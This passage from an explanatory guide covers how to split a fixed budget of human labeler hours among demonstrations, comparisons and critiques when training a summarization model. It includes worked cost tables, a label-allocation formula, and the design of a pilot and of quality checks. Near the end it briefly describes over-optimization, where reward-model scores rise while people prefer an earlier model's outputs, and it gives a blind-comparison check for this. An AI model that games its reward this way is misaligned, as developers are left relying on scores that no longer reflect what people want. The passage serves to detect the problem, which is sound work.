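In four simulated tasks, this worked as well as or better than always choosing the cheapest format or the one most likely to get an answer. But the simulated feedback was always accurate, and the researchers supplied the costs and response rates, which a developer would have to measure.

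Larian and colleagues describe a teaching algorithm that tries to use few environments and then few feedback items, but it does not account for human time. The algorithm lists every constraint on the reward that any available feedback could reveal. It repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most new constraints until the list is covered, then picks feedback items from those environments in the same way. With demonstrations in a small grid world, it needed 4.3 environments on average, while random selection used 5.2 and still missed most of the constraints.

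The simulated teacher knows the true reward and therefore every answer, which no developer does, so the algorithm's results show the most that careful selection could achieve. To account for human time, a developer could divide the number of new constraints each item provides by the minutes it takes.

### Spreading labels across tasks

A developer with several tasks must also decide which one gets the next label. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this for companies that use a model's cheap predictions and pay people for labels to correct them. For each task, let *A* be the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the predictions, *w* the task's importance, *c* the cost of a label and *n* the number bought so far. One more label reduces the weighted error, per unit of cost, by about

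$$\frac{w A}{c \, n^2}$$

The next label goes to the task with the highest value. For example, if two equally important tasks have ten labels each, at a cost of one per label, and *A* is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, their values are 0.04 and 0.01, so the first gets the next label. Over time, the number of labels for each task becomes proportional to the square root of *wA*/*c*. A task with four times the remaining variation gets twice as many labels. A task whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many, so total spending on it is still twice as high.

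Nobody knows *A* at the start, so Ye and colleagues first buy three labels per task and add an exploration bonus to the estimates. Their rule matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulation, but only up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 questions. The remaining variation differed tenfold between survey questions, but the ideal number of labels depends on its square root, so it differed only about threefold. An equal split was only about 10% worse than the ideal on the measure the rule is meant to minimize. A 4.5% saving on a 100-hour budget is 4.5 hours, and careful planning could easily take that long.

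A simpler method, which spread about half the budget equally and then fixed the split for the rest, did nearly as well on the survey. At the largest budget, it came within 1.9% of the ideal, compared with 1.2% for the rule that updated after every label. Both methods estimate averages from one kind of label, so choosing among kinds of feedback would require replacing *A*/*n* with a learning curve for each kind.

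### A hundred hours on short passages

The passage summaries from OpenAI's book project make a good worked example, because Wu and colleagues timed the labelers. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, in sets of three, 100 labeler-hours buys about 920 demonstrations or 3,300 comparisons. Suppose the developer keeps ten hours for a pilot and 15 for checks (both assumed). The other 75 hours could buy:

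| Split | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 692 | 0 | 692 |
| Equal numbers | 542 | 542 | 1,084 |
| Three comparisons per demonstration | 378 | 1,134 | 1,512 |
| Nine comparisons per demonstration | 198 | 1,784 | 1,982 |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A comparison is the better buy unless one more demonstration would improve the model as much as 3.6 more comparisons. The OpenAI experiment shows that comparisons are better once there are about 5,000 demonstrations, far more than can be collected in 75 hours. For smaller budgets, the best guide is the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, in which demonstrations alone did best below about 1,000 examples. Above that, three comparisons per demonstration did well.

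The three-to-one split is a reasonable choice. It takes 41 hours of demonstrations and 34 hours of comparisons, its total exceeds the 1,000 threshold, and 378 demonstrations should be enough to teach the model what a summary looks like. The times are measured, but the ratio and the threshold come from other tasks and models, so applying them here is an assumption. If the 379th demonstration would still be worth more than 3.6 comparisons, the developer should keep buying demonstrations.

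The developer buys the demonstrations first, trains a model on them, and then has labelers compare that model's summaries. It makes sense to buy the comparisons in two or three batches and retrain in between, so that each batch compares summaries from the latest model.

### When demonstrations cost ten times as much

Now suppose a good answer to the task depends on an idea that is hard to find. A demonstration takes 65 minutes, and half the attempts aren't good enough to train on. Labelers can still say what is wrong with a model's answer. The model uses each critique to revise its answer, and the labeler checks whether the revision is better.

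| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 65 minutes | Assumed, ten times the measured 6.5 |
| Usable demonstrations | 50% | Assumed |
| Comparison, in sets of three | 1.8 minutes | Measured on passages, assumed here |
| Reading the material | 2.5 minutes | Measured on passages, assumed here |
| Finding the fault and writing the critique | 2.5 minutes | Assumed |
| Checking the revision | 1.5 minutes | Measured for comparing summaries, assumed here |
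| Revisions good enough to train on | 60% | Assumed |

A critique with a checked revision takes 6.5 minutes, the same as a demonstration on the ordinary passages. Since only 60% of revisions are usable, each good one costs 10.8 minutes. On the ordinary passages, writing the summary directly is therefore cheaper, assuming nearly all the demonstrations are usable. On the hard task, a usable demonstration costs 130 minutes, or 12 times as much as a usable revision. Here is what 75 hours buys:

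| Plan | Good outputs to imitate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages, demonstrations | 378 | 1,134 |
| Hard task, same hours on each kind as before | 19 | 1,134 |
| Hard task, demonstrations, three comparisons for each usable one | 33 | 100 |
| Hard task, critiques, three comparisons for each usable revision | 277 | 832 |

The last plan spends 50 hours on 462 critiques and their checks, and 25 hours on comparisons. It is the best of the three plans for the hard task unless a good demonstration is worth more than 12 good revisions, or fewer than 5% of revisions are usable. The first exception is possible because a demonstration may contain an idea that neither the model nor the critic would have found, and a few such ideas could matter more than hundreds of small repairs.

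Reading time is the assumption most likely to reverse the choice. If the material takes 61 minutes to read and the writing still takes four, a demonstration takes 65 minutes. A critique with a checked revision also takes 65 minutes, or 108 per usable revision. If demonstrations are as reliable as they are on short passages, they are the better buy at 65 minutes each. Using each reading for more than one task also saves more time with long material. One person can read a document once and produce a demonstration and three comparisons in about 70 minutes, compared with 130 if two people each read it.

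The plan also depends on labelers recognizing a better answer. Suppose 60% of revisions are real improvements. If labelers judge revisions correctly 90% of the time, about 7% of those they accept will be no better than the originals. At 75% accuracy, the figure rises to 18%, and it takes nearly three comparisons to get as much information as from one at 90%.

A model that can't yet produce anything worth criticizing needs some demonstrations first. Collecting 100 usable demonstrations of the hard task would take 217 hours. Demonstrating 100 easier versions would take about 11 hours at the ordinary rate and might teach the model the right format, though it is another assumption that this would carry over to the hard task. The remaining 64 hours would be enough for about 237 good revisions and 712 comparisons.

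### The pilot

At the ordinary time per item, 40 demonstrations, 60 comparisons and 30 critiques with checked revisions take 9.4 hours. The same labelers should do all three jobs, in random order, so that practice and tiredness don't favor one kind of feedback. On the hard task, the time set aside for 40 demonstrations is enough for only four, but four are enough to show whether a demonstration takes closer to an hour or ten minutes.

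The pilot only needs to be precise enough for the decision. If 18 of the 30 revisions are usable, the true share is probably between 42% and 75%. That range is wide, but all of it is far above the 5% at which demonstrations would become the better choice.

The comparisons are most useful if two labelers each judge the same 30 pairs. Assuming that one output is always better and that the labelers' mistakes are independent, 82% agreement means each labeler is wrong about 10% of the time, and 63% agreement means about 25%. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate, but it is good enough to reveal a serious problem.

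This pilot is too small to show how much each kind of feedback improves the trained model. The developer can measure that during the main purchase by training one copy of the model on everything bought so far and another with a random half of one kind removed. Suppose going from 190 to 380 demonstrations raises the score by one point, and going from 570 to 1,130 comparisons raises it by three. The extra demonstrations took about 20 hours, or 0.05 points an hour, and the extra comparisons took about 17 hours, or 0.18 points an hour. Repeating the test with different random halves shows how much of the difference is noise.

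### Checks and stopping

Six of the 15 hours kept for checks go to carefully rechecking 60 randomly chosen labels, at an assumed six minutes each. If six are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 20%. A rate near 20% would be a reason to fix the instructions before buying more labels.

The developer spends the other nine hours checking for over-optimization. It keeps 100 passages out of training and has three models summarize each one: the model trained only on demonstrations, one from the middle of reinforcement learning and the final one. Labelers compare all three summaries without knowing which model wrote each, which takes 5.4 minutes per passage. Every pair of models gets 100 judgments, enough to measure a win rate to within about ten percentage points. If the reward model's scores rose from the middle to the end of training but people prefer the middle model's summaries,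 the developer should use the middle model. Any hours left should go to comparisons of the later outputs, where the reward model was wrong.

The test should include the demonstration-only model because training on comparisons can make a model worse. The summarizer that Banerjee and colleagues trained needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover from its early drop, and this plan buys 1,134. If the final model loses to the demonstration-only model, the developer should use the demonstration-only model and not count on a few hundred more comparisons to fix the problem.

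A developer should stop buying a kind of feedback when its last batch improved the model less per hour than another kind did and repeated runs confirm the difference. One poor batch isn't enough evidence, because performance can fall before it rises. The developer should stop sooner if labelers agree no more often than they would by chance, because more labels of that kind won't help until the instructions or the labelers change. If no kind's next batch seems worth the hours it would take, the remaining hours are better spent on another task.
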